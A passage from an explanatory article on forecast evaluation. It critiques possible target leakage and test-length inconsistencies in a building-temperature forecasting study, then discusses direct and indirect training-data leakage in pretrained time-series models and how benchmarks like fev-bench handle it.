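The error falls by more than two thirds between the one-day and two-week tests. The error of a recursive forecast from one origin would normally grow with the length of the test. With observed lags, the length should make little difference, and the fall could come from easier days or better features. Saha and Shinde add features at each stage, so the rows are for different models. They attribute the larger errors over longer periods to "accumulating uncertainties", which would fit recursive lags, at least in the last two rows. They also call the one-week result the best, although the two-week error in their table is lower.

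One of their features raises a separate question. They define the difference between two neighboring zones as

ΔT_ij(t) = T_i(t) − T_j(t).

If t is the time being predicted, this column is calculated from the temperature that the model is supposed to forecast. A difference of 0.5°F doesn't give zone i's temperature by itself, but adding zone j's temperature at t gives it exactly. If t is the latest time for which the forecaster has readings, the feature is legitimate. The formula doesn't show which meaning the program uses, and the abstract doesn't state whether the lagged temperatures were recorded or predicted.

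The lengths of the last two tests are also hard to reconcile with the data. Saha and Shinde's validation period, the second half of 2022, is too short for a one-year test. Sun and colleagues describe the full record as running from January 2022 to June 2024, which is exactly 2.5 years, so a 2.5-year test would have to include the training months unless Saha and Shinde had other data.

Neither this evidence nor the gap between 4.20 and 0.101 proves a leak. Sun and colleagues modeled each room separately, in steps of 15 minutes or an hour, without including neighboring rooms. Saha and Shinde used information about neighbors and apparently kept the original five-minute steps. The test periods also differ, because Sun and colleagues tested on the first half of 2024. Better features could explain part of the gap.

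Three results would show how much of the test score reflects forecasting skill: the error of a last-value forecast from each origin, the errors of both models at one hour, one day and two weeks, and whether overwriting the temperatures after the origin changes the forecasts. Saha and Shinde report that their method reduced the error by 20% to 35% compared with simpler versions trained in one stage. That comparison doesn't help separate skill from leakage, because the simpler versions may have filled their lags in the same way.

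### Test series that the model has already seen

A correctly run rolling-origin test can still give too good a score if the model had already learned from the test data when the analyst received the model. This is a risk with pretrained forecasting models, which train on large collections of series and can then forecast a new one without further training. Overwriting the analyst's file does not reveal this, because the information is already in the model's parameters.

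Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data used by 22 such models. Only 6% of the 401 datasets they found had never been used to train any of the models. One set of Australian electricity records was used to train some models and test others.

The overlap is hard to find by name. The same electricity dataset appears as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL" in different collections. Two collections include ride-sharing data from the same source under the same name, but one contains Uber trips and the other Lyft trips.

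Meyer and colleagues call the reuse of the same data direct leakage. They also describe indirect leakage, in which the model never sees the test series but learns from related series covering the same period. They cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) in which a model forecast metro ridership in Madrid after training on bus, train and road data but no metro data. The mean absolute error was 439 when the training data ended before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued through it.

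That is close to the worst case, because nearly all the training series resembled the target. Meyer and colleagues therefore ran a harder test. They trained a small network on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and had it forecast another index, the S&P 500, through the crash of early 2020. In one version the seven indices stopped in December 2019, and in the other they ran to December 2020. Up to the beginning of May, the average error was about 217 in the first version and 190 in the second, and the later data helped in eight of ten runs. After May the two versions were equally accurate, which suggests that the advantage came from training on data from the crash. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the effect in large commercial and research models is still unknown.

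One proposal sets two requirements for a clean test. The test data must be new, so that no model could have trained on them, and the whole test period must come after the latest training data of every model in the comparison. This makes the benchmark's designers responsible for keeping the test clean and leaves developers free to train on any data.

Shchur and colleagues rely on disclosure instead. Anyone who submits a pretrained model to fev-bench must report which of the 100 tasks overlap with the model's training data. The benchmark then replaces the model's scores on those tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model. The reported overlap was 28% for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and zero for Chronos-2, the model with the best overall results. Moirai-2.0's average therefore includes Chronos-Bolt's scores on more than a quarter of the tasks.

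The substitution does not seem to determine the ranking. When Shchur and colleagues removed Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks reported to overlap with any remaining model's training data, the order of the other models stayed the same. But the method depends on developers knowing and reporting what they trained on, since outsiders don't yet have a reliable way to detect overlap. The method also doesn't address indirect leakage.

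The two groups disagree about data recorded at different frequencies. The fev-bench rules allow a model trained on hourly demand to be tested on daily totals of the same demand. Meyer and colleagues count this as indirect leakage because both versions contain the same trends and cycles. Their view seems safer in the supplier's case. The hourly readings add up to the daily total, so a model that has memorized them could also reproduce the total.

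Shchur and colleagues describe two designs that avoid the problem entirely. Organizers can keep the test data secret, as some contests do, or collect forecasts before the events happen. But developers can't see where their model fails on secret data, and forecasts of future events can take months to score. The supplier can more easily test a pretrained model on its own demand from after the period covered by the model's training data. The training data then can't include the town's own record or the records of neighboring towns for the test weeks.
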